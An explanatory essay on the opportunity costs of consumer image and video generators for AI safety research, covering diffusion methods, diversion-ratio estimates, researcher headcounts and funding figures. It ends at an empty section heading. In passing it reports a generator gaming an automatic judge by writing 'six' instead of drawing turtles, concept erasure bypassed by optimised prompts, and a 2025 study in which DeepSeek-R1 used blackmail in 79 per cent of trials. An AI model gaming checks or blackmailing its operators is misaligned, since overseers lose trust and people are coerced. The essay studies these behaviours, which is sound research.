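# Opportunity costs of consumer image and video generation for AI safety research

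## The question and the terms it uses

Consumer media generators are AI models that companies sell or give to the public to make images or video from a prompt, usually a sentence or two of description. DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion, Midjourney, Veo and the since-closed Sora are among the best known. They are the form of AI progress that the public sees most readily, because judging a picture takes no expertise. They also use skilled researchers, investors' money, computer chips, and the attention of voters and politicians, all of which other people want. The opportunity cost of using a resource is the value of its best alternative use. People who worry about advanced AI have therefore asked whether the generators take resources away from work on making AI safe. They have also asked whether the generators make a disaster more likely in their own right.

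### From noise to picture

Many of these generators are diffusion models. In *Image Generation Models*, Shirvani (2026) explains the name by comparing diffusion to a sugar cube dissolving in tea until no trace of the cube remains. A diffusion model learns to run a similar process in reverse. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) blended real images with random amounts of noise, which looks like static, and trained a neural network to predict the added noise at each of a thousand noise levels. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program removes a little of that estimate, and the cycle repeats until a clean image is left. A language component converts the prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the network uses each time it estimates the noise. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*,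 Ho and Salimans (2022) found a simple way to strengthen the prompt's influence. At each step, the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program uses (1 + w) × (estimate with prompt) − w × (estimate without prompt). A larger w exaggerates the difference between the two estimates, so the pictures fit the prompt better but vary less.

All those passes take computing power. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimate that training the strongest diffusion models of the day took the equivalent of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, a data-centre graphics chip, and that generating 50,000 sample images took about five days on one newer A100. They reduced the computation by adding and removing the noise in a compressed version of the image and expanding the result into pixels once, at the end.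 Others found ways to skip steps, which Shirvani says made generation 10 to 50 times faster. Video takes more computing power because the model has to keep people and objects consistent from frame to frame, and Shirvani counts the much higher computing demands among the main obstacles to video generation. Some generators instead predict an image piece by piece, much as a chatbot predicts words, but they also add to the demand for chips.

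### Safety, alignment and the size of a disaster

AI safety is the field of technical and policy work on preventing serious harm from AI. Alignment research is the part of it that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities "in line with human intentions, values, or norms". They call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. A system can do what its user intends and still be unsafe, as when a video generator forges a politician's speech on request. Such a forgery is a deepfake, a synthetic image, video or recording that falsely depicts a real person or event.

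The image-generation literature also uses the word "alignment", but to mean how closely an image matches its prompt. In *Generative Models* (2026), the steering method above improves "alignment" in that sense. An engineer who gets an image model to put the red cube on the left when asked has made a system do what its user wanted, but it would be a stretch to call this alignment research, whose hardest problem is a system capable enough to deceive the people trying to correct it. Anyone who measures the overlap between the two fields by searching for the word in job titles or abstracts will therefore find far more overlap than there is.

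Alignment researchers worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These are mostly language-based systems that can use tools. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, as distinct from work that makes them safer.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of major institutions. Existential risk is the narrower and worse risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. A worldwide tyranny that no later generation could overthrow might count as existential even if it killed hardly anyone.

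### How the question arose

Image generators came into wide use in 2022. *Artificial intelligence image generators bring delight*, a World Economic Forum article from that autumn, reports that OpenAI showed its generator to selected users in April and dropped the waiting list in September. By then, more than 1.5 million people were using it to make over 2 million images a day. Stable Diffusion came out in August. A Midjourney picture won an American art contest, Getty Images refused to carry AI-generated work, and Meta and Google announced video generators within weeks of each other. The article discusses concerns about disinformation, harmful content, copyright and bias, but does not mention extinction.

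It hardly came up among people who did worry about extinction, either. In January 2023 someone asked on LessWrong, a forum where researchers and amateurs discuss AI risk, why image models got so much less attention there in connection with alignment than the large language models behind chatbots. The asker suggested that language models might have caught on first, after which people studied them because everyone else did. Language models might also be more dangerous, perhaps because the only alignment risk in an image generator comes from its language embedding. Or they might be no more dangerous, but easier to use for alignment experiments.

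The LessWrong answer relied on a distinction that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then spending a year at OpenAI, had drawn two months earlier in *Reform AI Alignment*. He half-jokingly split the field into two denominations. The "Orthodox", whom he associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worry almost entirely about an AI agent that pursues its own goals and deceives people while it works to destroy them. They see the dangers of existing systems such as DALL-E 2 as basically trivial by comparison. The "Reform" camp worries at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as a weapon, and it values research on existing systems as one of the few ways to learn which safety ideas work. According to the answer, Reform researchers have reason to care about image models because misleading images and racial bias are real problems for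 machine vision. For the Orthodox, it argued that vision looks much less frightening than language, because many species have seen, moved or smelled better than humans for hundreds of millions of years without ever threatening the advantage that language gives us.

This is a plausible explanation of what researchers paid attention to, though the writer offered it as a guess and asked people in both camps to confirm it. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting under Aaronson's post, agreed that the Orthodox see it roughly that way. He asked how, concretely, studying DALL-E's failures would reveal which methods could align a possibly deceptive agent.

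The animal comparison is weaker as an argument about danger. Hawks see very well, but engineers have never been able to attach a hawk's visual system to a planner, as they can with a video model. A video model that predicts how an environment changes over time and in response to actions is a world model, and an AI agent could use it to choose what to do next.

The exchange also does not address resources. It concerns which systems alignment researchers chose to study. Whether the people who build image models would otherwise have done alignment work is a separate question, and answering it requires some accounting of resources.

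### The accounting

The bookkeeping starts from a counterfactual: what would have happened to a given person, dollar or chip if media generators had progressed more slowly. Let R stand for the resources that the generators absorb. Let d, the diversion ratio, stand for the share of R that would otherwise have gone to alignment. Progress in media generation may also bring alignment resources that it would not have had, as when a donor sees a convincing fake video, starts to take AI seriously and writes a cheque. Call those new resources G. Then

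net loss to alignment = d × R − G

and a negative result means that alignment comes out ahead.

R is the number that makes headlines, but a large R does not by itself show that alignment research loses anything, since the loss is zero if the diversion ratio d is zero. The world spends far more on cosmetics than on alignment research, yet ending that spending would add little to alignment, because almost none of the money would have gone there. If the generators absorb 10 billion dollars and d is one in ten thousand, alignment loses 1 million. If they absorb only 50 million but a fifth of it would have gone to alignment, the loss is 10 million. G can offset either loss. Alignment breaks even when d equals G divided by R, so when R is large, even a very small d can cause a net loss.

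The hard term to estimate is d, because nobody can observe the slower world. It also differs by resource. A computer-vision researcher, a venture capitalist's dollar and an hour on a chip each have a different next-best use, so researchers, money, computing power and attention each need their own estimate. Adding these estimates together is risky because a freed chip is worth little to an alignment team that has nobody to run experiments on it.

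People tend to forget that resources not spent on media generators may go to frontier models rather than to alignment or something as harmless as perfume. If so, the generators could slow the more dangerous work, and someone worried about extinction might be glad of them. *ghiblification is good actually*, a LessWrong post about the craze for AI pictures in the style of the Japanese animator Hayao Miyazaki, argues similarly that OpenAI has limited computing power, and that whatever serves millions of picture requests can't be used to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals people at nearly all mental work. The post concedes that popular pictures also excite investors and pay for more chips, but holds that chips are scarce for now.

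CivAI's *Sora is helpful for AGI* argues the opposite. It says that OpenAI wants to build a simulator of the world, and that views, likes and comments on a video app give it rich feedback for improving the model. If that is right, some work that looks like a distraction from frontier research is part of it. Posters in another LessWrong thread, *why is openai releasing products like sora and atlas*, suspected that the motive was advertising revenue. Pursuing that revenue may divert resources from frontier work now, but the income can also fund a later frontier model. None of these arguments includes measurements, and they differ on both the sign and the size of the effect.

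Suppose, as an invented example, that media generators absorb 1,000 million dollars in a year. Had they progressed more slowly, 1 per cent of that money (10 million) would have gone to alignment and 30 per cent (300 million) to frontier models, with the rest going to films, games, advertising software or no particular use. Suppose also that public amazement at the generators brings alignment 4 million dollars in new donations. Alignment then has a net loss of 6 million dollars, while frontier models have 300 million less. Whether the world is safer depends on how the good done by a dollar of alignment research compares with the harm done by a dollar of frontier spending, which this calculation can't determine. The loss to alignment outweighs the slowdown only if a dollar of alignment research does more good than fifty dollars of frontier spending do harm. If the same amazement also draws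 350 million dollars of new investment into frontier models, there is no slowdown, because frontier models gain 50 million overall while alignment still loses 6 million.

### Lost resources and added risk

Fewer alignment resources presumably mean somewhat more risk of disaster. The formula already counts that effect under lost resources, so it is cleaner to keep the second question for other ways the generators could raise risk, such as the fakes people make with them, methods developed for them that other AI systems adopt, or races they start between companies. The second question concerns marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the amount by which a model's release raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. For example, a forged video that someone could have made just as well with old editing software does not add to marginal risk.

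The answer to one question can be yes while the answer to the other is no. A hundred gifted people who would have joined alignment teams might instead build a video generator that makes harmless clips of cats, shares no methods with anything dangerous and prompts no rival to move faster. Alignment would have lost a hundred researchers, but the product itself would have added no risk. In another case, the same hundred people would otherwise have made visual effects for films, so alignment would lose nobody, but someone might use their generator to fake a missile launch during a nuclear crisis, more realistically than any earlier tool could, and a government might believe it.

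## Researchers: would people who build image and video models otherwise work on alignment?

So few people work on alignment that a hundred more would make a real difference. Building image and video models takes some of the same skills, since people in both fields train large neural networks and try to work out why they fail. Some people who build these models may therefore have worked on alignment otherwise. Whether alignment has lost researchers this way depends on how many people build the models and, much more, on what they would have done instead.

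### How many people work on AI safety

In 2022 a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good, estimated that 300 people worked on technical AI safety and 100 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, a discussion on the same forum, the writer gives 2025 figures of about 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers. These are full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

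For the 2025 figures, the writer listed about 70 technical organisations and 45 non-technical ones, then guessed the number of safety workers at each from its staff page, LinkedIn and its published research. Readers soon found mistakes. The list gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, 10 technical workers, but someone who works there said it had about 18. One organisation appeared twice. The list also counted 25 non-technical workers at a Cambridge research centre, though a member of the centre thought perhaps a quarter of its work dealt with the most advanced AI.

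The count is probably too low, because it misses people who do safety research in ordinary university departments or at companies that don't call themselves safety organisations. One reader noticed that the 2025 version had also raised the figures for earlier years, and inferred that the latest total might need to rise by 50 to 100 per cent, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical workers. The field has presumably also grown since then. The curve that best fits the 2025 data rises by 21 per cent a year, and another year at that rate would take the technical count from 600 to about 730 in 2026. Fewer people work on alignment itself, because the count includes people who test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from hackers or forecast AI progress.

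### What a small diversion would mean

It is hard to count the people who build media generators, because the large companies that make them also make chatbots, and an engineer who speeds up training may contribute to both. Counting papers doesn't solve this, since a paper about video may be about detecting pedestrians rather than generating films. Safety's share of AI papers is just as hard to measure, because "alignment" can simply mean matching a picture to its prompt.

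So take 10,000 people as an assumption. The table gives the loss to alignment for three values of the diversion ratio d.

| Diversion ratio d | People lost to alignment | As a share of 600 technical safety workers | As a share of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 17% | 8% |
| 5% | 500 | 83% | 42% |

A loss of ten people would be hard to detect, but a loss of 100 would be a sixth of the technical field on the lower count. That is slightly fewer people than one cohort of MATS, a research fellowship that trains newcomers to AI safety and says it places about 120 fellows with mentors each time.

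### What sets the diversion ratio

For people, it helps to split d into three parts: the share of media-generation workers who would want an alignment job (w), the share of those who could get one (h), and the share of the resulting hires who would add to the field rather than take a place from someone else (n). Then

d = w × h × n

If 5 per cent wanted to move, and a fifth of them found jobs, and half of those hires were additional, then d would be 0.5 per cent, or 50 people out of 10,000. These inputs are invented to illustrate that d can be small even when a fair number of people are interested.

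Pay affects how many would want to move to alignment. MATS offers its fellows a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, equivalent to $65,000 a year, plus housing, meals and $12,000 worth of computing. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns*, by MATS co-director Kidd (2023), says MATS grants were well below what its typical participant could earn from an industry internship, though well above comparable academic pay. Kidd listed this among the deliberate barriers that made MATS less attractive than similar industry programmes, because it wanted people motivated by reducing catastrophic risk from AI. An engineer who builds video models for the salary or for love of film would probably not meet that criterion, and might never apply.

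Financial worries can also hold back people who want to work on AI safety. Marius Hobbhahn recalls in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) that, as a doctoral student in machine learning, he wanted to work on safety but worried about his finances and career stability. He says a personal grant removed the excuse. A well-paid job in media generation could plausibly have led someone like him to choose that work instead.

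Skills are less of an obstacle, judging by how MATS chose its fellows in 2026. For its empirical research track, it weighted research skills at 50%, technical execution at 35% and soft skills at 15%. It left the research score unchanged if the applicant's experience directly matched the projects they had applied for, but multiplied it by 0.85 if the experience was adjacent and by 0.60 if it was distant. If scores were out of 100, an applicant with 90 for research, 90 for technical execution and 70 for soft skills would total 87 with direct experience, about 80 with adjacent experience and 69 with distant experience. Machine-learning engineering makes up half of the technical score, and MATS doesn't discount it for people who learned it by working on image or video models. A strong researcher from a video team would therefore have a decent chance, but would score lower than an equally strong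 one who had already done some safety research.

The number of places may matter more than pay or skills. About 2,200 people applied to MATS for that cohort, and it made about 120 offers. If another hundred applicants had come from media generation and were as good as the rest, about five would have got in, displacing five others. The field might have gained a little if the newcomers were better than the people they displaced, but its size would not have changed, so n would be zero.

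In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* (2026), a podcast interview with Kidd, host Nathan Labenz reports that AI safety remains hard to break into even though many organisations are hiring. Both could be true if employers are short of experienced people while newcomers compete for training places. Employers have mostly wanted what MATS calls "iterators", who develop an existing research idea through repeated experiments. This also describes a good engineer on an image model. Labenz adds that this preference is starting to change as organisations grow and AI coding agents make the engineering easier. If so, alignment loses less than it used to when such an engineer stays in media generation.

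Funders also influence how many people the field can absorb. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that grantmakers have limited the growth of young organisations, sometimes on purpose, and that this discourages people from starting them. But a founder can create jobs instead of competing for one. MATS reports that a tenth of its alumni who graduated before 2025 have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. One of them, Hobbhahn, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and had 19 technical workers in the 2025 count. If he had gone to a video company instead, the headcount method would have recorded the loss of one person, but the true loss could have been closer to twenty, unless somebody else had founded something similar. So a few individual choices could do serious damage even if the average d is low.

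### Where safety researchers come from and where they go

The best evidence would be a list of people who left media generation and the jobs they took next. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety, and MATS have both surveyed people in the field, but neither reports how many came from media generation. Their surveys still give some idea of who chooses safety work and why.

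In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, a fifth named the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, 12 per cent named effective altruism conferences, and 11 per cent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky. The funder found the sample partly through organisations it paid for, and knowing who was asking may have brought those organisations to mind. Even so, the results suggest that many people enter safety through a social circle or a body of writing that has persuaded them the problem is urgent. A computer-vision engineer who has encountered neither is unlikely to move into safety when a video project closes.

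The same grantmaker collected nine career stories, which describe varied alternatives to safety work. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, expected to go into finance and nearly took a job at Jane Street, a trading firm. Rachel Weinberg did web development for a time. Kidd was doing a physics doctorate and had been interested in climate change and nuclear winter. None of the nine mentions giving up image or video generation. However, the grantmaker acknowledges that it chose the stories, and a sample of nine could easily miss a small number of people moving between the two fields.

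According to Kidd's 2023 account of his trainees, the typical MATS participant was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only a tenth were undergraduates. He believed that most would have worked in AI anyway. Laboratories that build image models recruit from the same departments. The diversion ratio is therefore probably higher among graduate students choosing a first research topic than among engineers ten years into careers in computer graphics, who have more to give up and fewer friends in AI safety.

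Most people who enter the field seem to stay. MATS says that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Its survey from the third quarter of 2025 is inconsistent. In the table, between 83 and 100 per cent of respondents from each cohort work at AI safety organisations, but the written summary gives 50 to 80 per cent or more. Alumni chose whether to respond, which favours those who are successful or still committed. The table also lists at least half of each cohort as working at frontier AI companies, so the categories overlap, and we can't tell from someone's employer what work they do.

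This indirect evidence suggests that the diversion ratio is more likely to be well below 1 per cent than to be 5 per cent, at least for people already building media generators. Data on where staff at the main safety organisations worked previously could overturn that judgement.

### Are image researchers harmless?

Kidd's 2023 post also contains an argument for worrying less about image researchers. He was answering critics who feared that MATS would train people who then did capabilities research. He replied that one additional typical MATS participant working on safety would offset 5 to 10 additional typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy discoveries left to make and most capabilities researchers "do pointless stuff like image generation". Even if a cohort produced five capabilities researchers, which he thought very unlikely, he argued that they would cancel at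 most the good done by one safety researcher.

Kidd evidently used "pointless" to mean that image generation does little to bring general AI closer. If he was right, when a person builds image models instead of doing alignment, the world loses an alignment researcher but the danger barely increases. If the same person worked at a frontier laboratory, the world would still lose an alignment researcher, and the danger would increase too. Anyone who wants to pull people out of media generation therefore has to ask where they would go.

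Suppose slower progress frees the 10,000 people in the earlier example, and 1 per cent go to alignment while 30 per cent go to frontier models. Alignment gains 100 people and frontier models gain 3,000. If ten capabilities researchers offset the work of one safety researcher, the 3,000 offset the work of 300, and the net effect is equivalent to losing 200 safety researchers. At Kidd's lower ratio of five to one, it is equivalent to losing 500. In general, if k capabilities researchers offset the work of one safety researcher, the move does harm whenever the share going to frontier models is more than k times the share going to alignment.

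In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone who refers to MATS graduates as "our alumni" now puts k, the break-even ratio, much higher, at closer to 100 capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, though they don't think 10 is crazy. At 100, the 3,000 newcomers to frontier models offset only 30 safety researchers, so the same move produces a net gain equivalent to 70 safety researchers. Whether the move helps or hurts safety therefore depends on the value of k, which nobody has measured.

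One argument for a high k is that safety is the smaller field. Another commenter there imagines a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If 500 people join each side, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. In a simple model where a field's progress rises with the logarithm of its workforce, an extra person adds about 1/n, where n is the number already there. An extra safety researcher then adds 1/1,000 and an extra capabilities researcher 1/10,000, which gives Kidd's upper figure of ten. *AI safety undervalues founders* reports that frontier AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year since the debate about rapid growth in AI safety began in 2022. Under this model, each new employee at those companies adds less as they grow.

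But in the model, a 1 per cent gain in safety offsets a 1 per cent gain in capabilities, which sceptics dispute. If dangerous systems arrive before anyone knows how to control them, a better ratio of safety to capabilities researchers does little good. One commenter worries instead that some alignment methods make today's systems reliable enough to be useful, which speeds up capabilities, but may fail on systems much smarter than people. A researcher who develops only such methods would count as a gain for safety in Kidd's model but might do harm.

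Another commenter argues that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew, loosely speaking, out of efforts to interest talented people in extinction risk, and that these efforts may have done more harm than good if they are to blame for the companies. The grantmaker who wrote the post replies that the efforts should then also get credit for the wider movement against catastrophic risk, without which the world would face the danger with less understanding of it. The grantmaker also expects future recruitment to speed up AI development much less than past recruitment did, because AI now attracts so much money and interest for other reasons. This reply is more convincing about the future than about the past, when a handful of founders could change the course of the industry.

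The exact value of k hardly matters for MATS. The commenter with access to its career data says that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. At that ratio, the programme would be a net loss only if each capabilities researcher did more than eight times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. A plan to slow media generation has no such margin, because more of the people who left that field could go to frontier companies than to alignment.

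Kidd's remark about image generation has held up less well than his view of safety. He gave no count to show that most capabilities researchers did such work, and the premise that it contributes little to general AI is weaker now that developers build world models from video generators. OpenAI could also reassign the Sora team after closing the product, so researchers don't always stay in image generation. The argument also has an internal problem. If most capabilities researchers are harmless, the harm must come mainly from the others, and someone who moves to a frontier laboratory would do more harm than the typical researcher. If that person does ten times as much, a ratio of 100 for the typical researcher becomes 10 for them, and slowing media generation looks like a mistake again.

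### People whom AI progress brings in

Media generators might also lead some people to work on alignment. Someone who sees a computer generate a convincing portrait may start to wonder what else computers will soon do, and end up working on safety. These recruits count towards G, alignment's gains from the generators. If G is 20 people out of the assumed 10,000, alignment breaks even when d is 0.2 per cent, so a modest number of recruits could offset the whole loss.

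The evidence that AI progress moves people into safety work is mostly anecdotal and concerns language models. Adam Kaufman, now at the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, had assumed that superintelligence would not come in his lifetime. At Harvard he joined a reading group on AI safety, and he grew more convinced that the problem was urgent as language models kept getting smarter. He also credits the group's members and a conversation with Redwood's chief executive. His account doesn't mention image models, but of the nine in Coefficient Giving's collection, it most clearly links the choice to work on safety to watching AI improve.

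Coefficient Giving's larger survey can't show whether image generators drew people into AI safety. It was run in 2023 but mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and image generators reached the general public only near the end of that period. Its published list consists of groups, writers, organisations and training programmes, so it might not capture a respondent who had simply been startled by DALL-E 2. Coefficient Giving does observe that before 2023 many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism, whereas newcomers now more often meet the subject directly, as one would expect if AI's growing fame brought people in. But ChatGPT appeared within months of the image generators, and separating the two effects would require asking people which one first got their attention.

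The same fame also attracts people to capabilities research and to building media generators. Kidd acknowledged the fear that safety programmes would add to the excitement about AI, but replied that they recruited mainly through channels that safety-minded people already read. Media generators have no such filter. A striking video may inspire one student to study alignment and fifty to study video generation. Some of those fifty might otherwise have worked on alignment, so G and d can rise together.

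### Safety research on image models

Some people already in the safety field study image models, which can take time from their other work. If they would otherwise run similar experiments on a small language model, the opportunity cost is only the difference between what they would learn from each. Few full-time safety workers seem to specialise in image models, judging by the 2025 headcount. Its largest named technical categories are language-model safety and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), and it has no category for media generators.

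Safety research on models behind the frontier can still be useful. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* (2026) examines 521 safety papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, using a language model to score how far each one's main result depended on frontier AI. Of the 477 that could be scored, only 13 needed a frontier model, 157 benefited from stronger models but didn't require them, and 307 needed either a weaker model or none. About 86 per cent of the interpretability work could be done without frontier models, while most of the work on evaluations and benchmarks benefited to some extent from stronger ones. The scores are a language model's judgements of work that reviewers had already chosen as worth listing, and they provide little evidence about image models in particular.

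Interpretability is the best example of vision research that proved useful elsewhere. A researcher can find out what a neuron in an image classifier responds to by starting from random pixels and repeatedly adjusting them so that the neuron fires more strongly. For a neuron that detects curves, the result is a picture full of curves. Researchers can then trace the connections between neurons to see how the network combines simple detectors into complex ones, such as wheel and window detectors into a car detector. This work also showed that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

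Language models have the same problem. One common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is often easier to interpret than a neuron, and the technique also works on image generators. So the general method carried over. Researchers still look for meaningful parts, trace how they interact, then change one and check whether the output changes as predicted. But a feature that represents an intention to mislead a user later in a conversation is harder to recognise than one that represents a curve, which researchers can see in a picture. Agents are also harder to study because they may act over hundreds of steps and keep notes for themselves, whereas a classifier finishes in a single pass.

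Training methods can also transfer between vision and language models. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* describes a 2024 experiment on latent adversarial training, in which researchers disturb a model's internal activity during training so that it learns to behave well even when something unforeseen goes wrong. They tested the method on the image classifier ResNet-50 and on two language models. This is a good use of a vision model because it takes little compute and provides a second test of an idea meant for many kinds of network.

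Removing a concept from an image generator, such as nudity or a living artist's style, teaches a more discouraging lesson. One way of removing a concept reverses the step that makes a diffusion model follow its prompt more closely. Let a be the original model's estimate of the noise without a prompt and b its estimate when the prompt names the unwanted concept. The developer trains a new copy of the model so that, when it receives the same prompt, its estimate becomes

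a − s × (b − a)

where s is a positive number that sets the strength of the push. Instead of steering towards the concept, the new model steers away from it. Ordinary prompts for the concept then fail, but a determined attacker can often find an unusual string of words, or a specially optimised embedding, that brings it back. The training has hidden the concept without fully deleting it.

People who try to make language models forget dangerous knowledge run into the same problem, and a little further training can restore what seemed lost. The habit of attacking one's own fix before trusting it transfers well from images to text. Deleting a single concept works poorly for text because knowledge of how to break into a computer network, unlike a painter's style, is spread across ordinary facts about software. A capable agent can also work out what is missing or look it up online.

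With tuning to human preferences, the borrowing has mostly gone the other way. Developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives each output a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 per cent. The developers then adjust the generator to produce outputs that score highly. Researchers applied such methods to language models before the methods became common for image generators, so image researchers borrowed more from alignment research here than they contributed to it. Failures of the process are unusually easy to see in images. If developers push a generator too hard towards a high score, its pictures may all take on the same glossy look. If an automatic judge checks that a picture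 contains six turtles, the generator may learn to write the word "six" on it instead of drawing the animals.

Language models can cheat a flawed scorer in the same way, but anyone can see when a turtle is missing from a picture. Much alignment research is about work that people can't easily check, such as a long computer program with a subtle flaw or a plan whose effects appear months later. People can easily say which picture they prefer, so success with pictures gives little reason to expect success with agents.

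Watermarking is the furthest of these from alignment. A developer hides a pattern in an image's pixels, or in the noise from which generation starts, and a detector later checks for it. If the pattern consists of 100 binary digits, an unmarked picture should match about 50 of them by chance. The odds of it matching 90 or more are below one in ten quadrillion, so anyone who finds 90 matches can be confident that the mark is there. Cropping, compression or deliberate tampering can destroy some of the digits, so designers compete with people who want to remove the mark. The same statistical reasoning applies to text, where a developer can slightly favour certain words, though a short message provides much less evidence.

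In Aaronson's terms, watermarking is a Reform project because it helps against people who misuse AI. It does almost nothing about the Orthodox concern, which is an AI with aims of its own. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* also covers *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study in which researchers gave language models a role in a fictional company to test whether they would act against it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, used blackmail in 79 per cent of the main trials. A watermark on its messages could have shown that an AI wrote them, but not why it chose blackmail or how to train it to choose differently.

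## Money: venture capital for media generation and grants for AI safety

Researchers can change fields, but most of the money in media generation belongs to funds that have promised their clients a return and can't give it away. So although media generation companies attract more outside money than AI safety does, very little of it was ever likely to fund alignment research.

### What investors put into video companies

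In July 2026 investors agreed to put RMB19.04 billion, about $2.8 billion, into the subsidiary that runs Kling, the video generator of the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. The deal valued the subsidiary at $18 billion, according to CIW's *Kling AI hits RMB850M as Kuaishou secures RMB19B round* (2026), and allowed more investors to join, up to a total of RMB20.45 billion. By September a Chinese AI investment fund and another investor had agreed to invest RMB1.4 billion, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). That apparently filled the round, at about $3 billion.

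Runway, an American company that sells video tools to film-makers and advertisers, raised $308 million in April 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *AI video generation startup Runway raises $308M round at $3B valuation*, 2025). It raised another $315 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $5.3 billion (Bloomberg Law, *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding*, 2026). Runway's rival Luma announced a $900 million round led by the Saudi company HUMAIN in November 2025, according to Mean CEO, a business blog that cites Luma's press release.

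Industry-wide totals are less reliable. NeuronFeed's *Best AI Video Tools* (2026), a directory of start-ups, lists $1.4 billion for 2024, $2.3 billion for 2025 and $1.7 billion for 2026 so far. The 2026 figure is less than Kling's round alone, so the directory evidently omits some deals. Three billion dollars a year is a reasonable working estimate.

That number leaves out what Google spends on Veo or ByteDance on its Seedance model, because those companies pay from their own budgets. It also counts money when investors commit it, which may be years before a company spends it. Anthropic is an extreme case. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts $141 billion raised and $131 billion still on hand, based on the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 to go public.

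Even so, video is a small part of AI investment. Generative AI application start-ups raised more than $95 billion in 2025, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence figures reported in TV Technology's *S&P*. Anthropic raised $65 billion in its May 2026 round, more than twenty times what Kling raised.

### What donors put into safety

The most complete list of safety funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website where donors finance charitable projects. Many of its figures are the compiler's best guesses from public information. The totals in the last row are sums of the bulletin's figures.

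| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
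| Total | about 566 | about 1,850 |

Coefficient Giving dominates both columns. Manifund reached $409 million by adding two of Coefficient Giving's public grant lists, one of which covers catastrophic risks in general. The funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower total of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. One grant of $160 million, about half the size of Runway's latest round, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

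The table counts some money twice. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, also helps fund the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Coefficient has given $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also makes grants. The double counting has little effect on the 2026 total, which falls by less than 4 per cent without Lightcone Commons, BlueDot, Manifund and the small Transformative AI Fund, all of which mostly pass on other people's money.

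The larger doubt is whether all the expected money will arrive. By 1 November, the OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it described in June, and Longview had taken down the page with its $200 million target. Excluding those two funders and the four that pass money on, the total for 2026 is about $1.3 billion.

Adding grantees' announcements to funders' totals would count the same dollars twice. For example, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, secured over $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt Sciences and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

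The table also covers areas other than alignment, including policy work, training courses and the welfare of AI systems, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme extends to biological threats and AI's effects on young people. The Alignment Project, a fund purely for alignment run by the British government's AI Security Institute, is much smaller. It has £27 million, of which £5.6 million comes from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, public bodies in Canada and Australia, and two funders from Manifund's list, so adding the £27 million to the table would count some money twice.

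These figures exclude the safety research that AI companies fund themselves, which could be a large omission. A hypothetical company with 200 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year in pay and computing, would spend $200 million a year, half of what Coefficient gave in 2025. Even a company's own accountants might struggle to calculate the real number, because managers can disagree about whether a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably is alignment research or product development.

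### What a small diversion would cost

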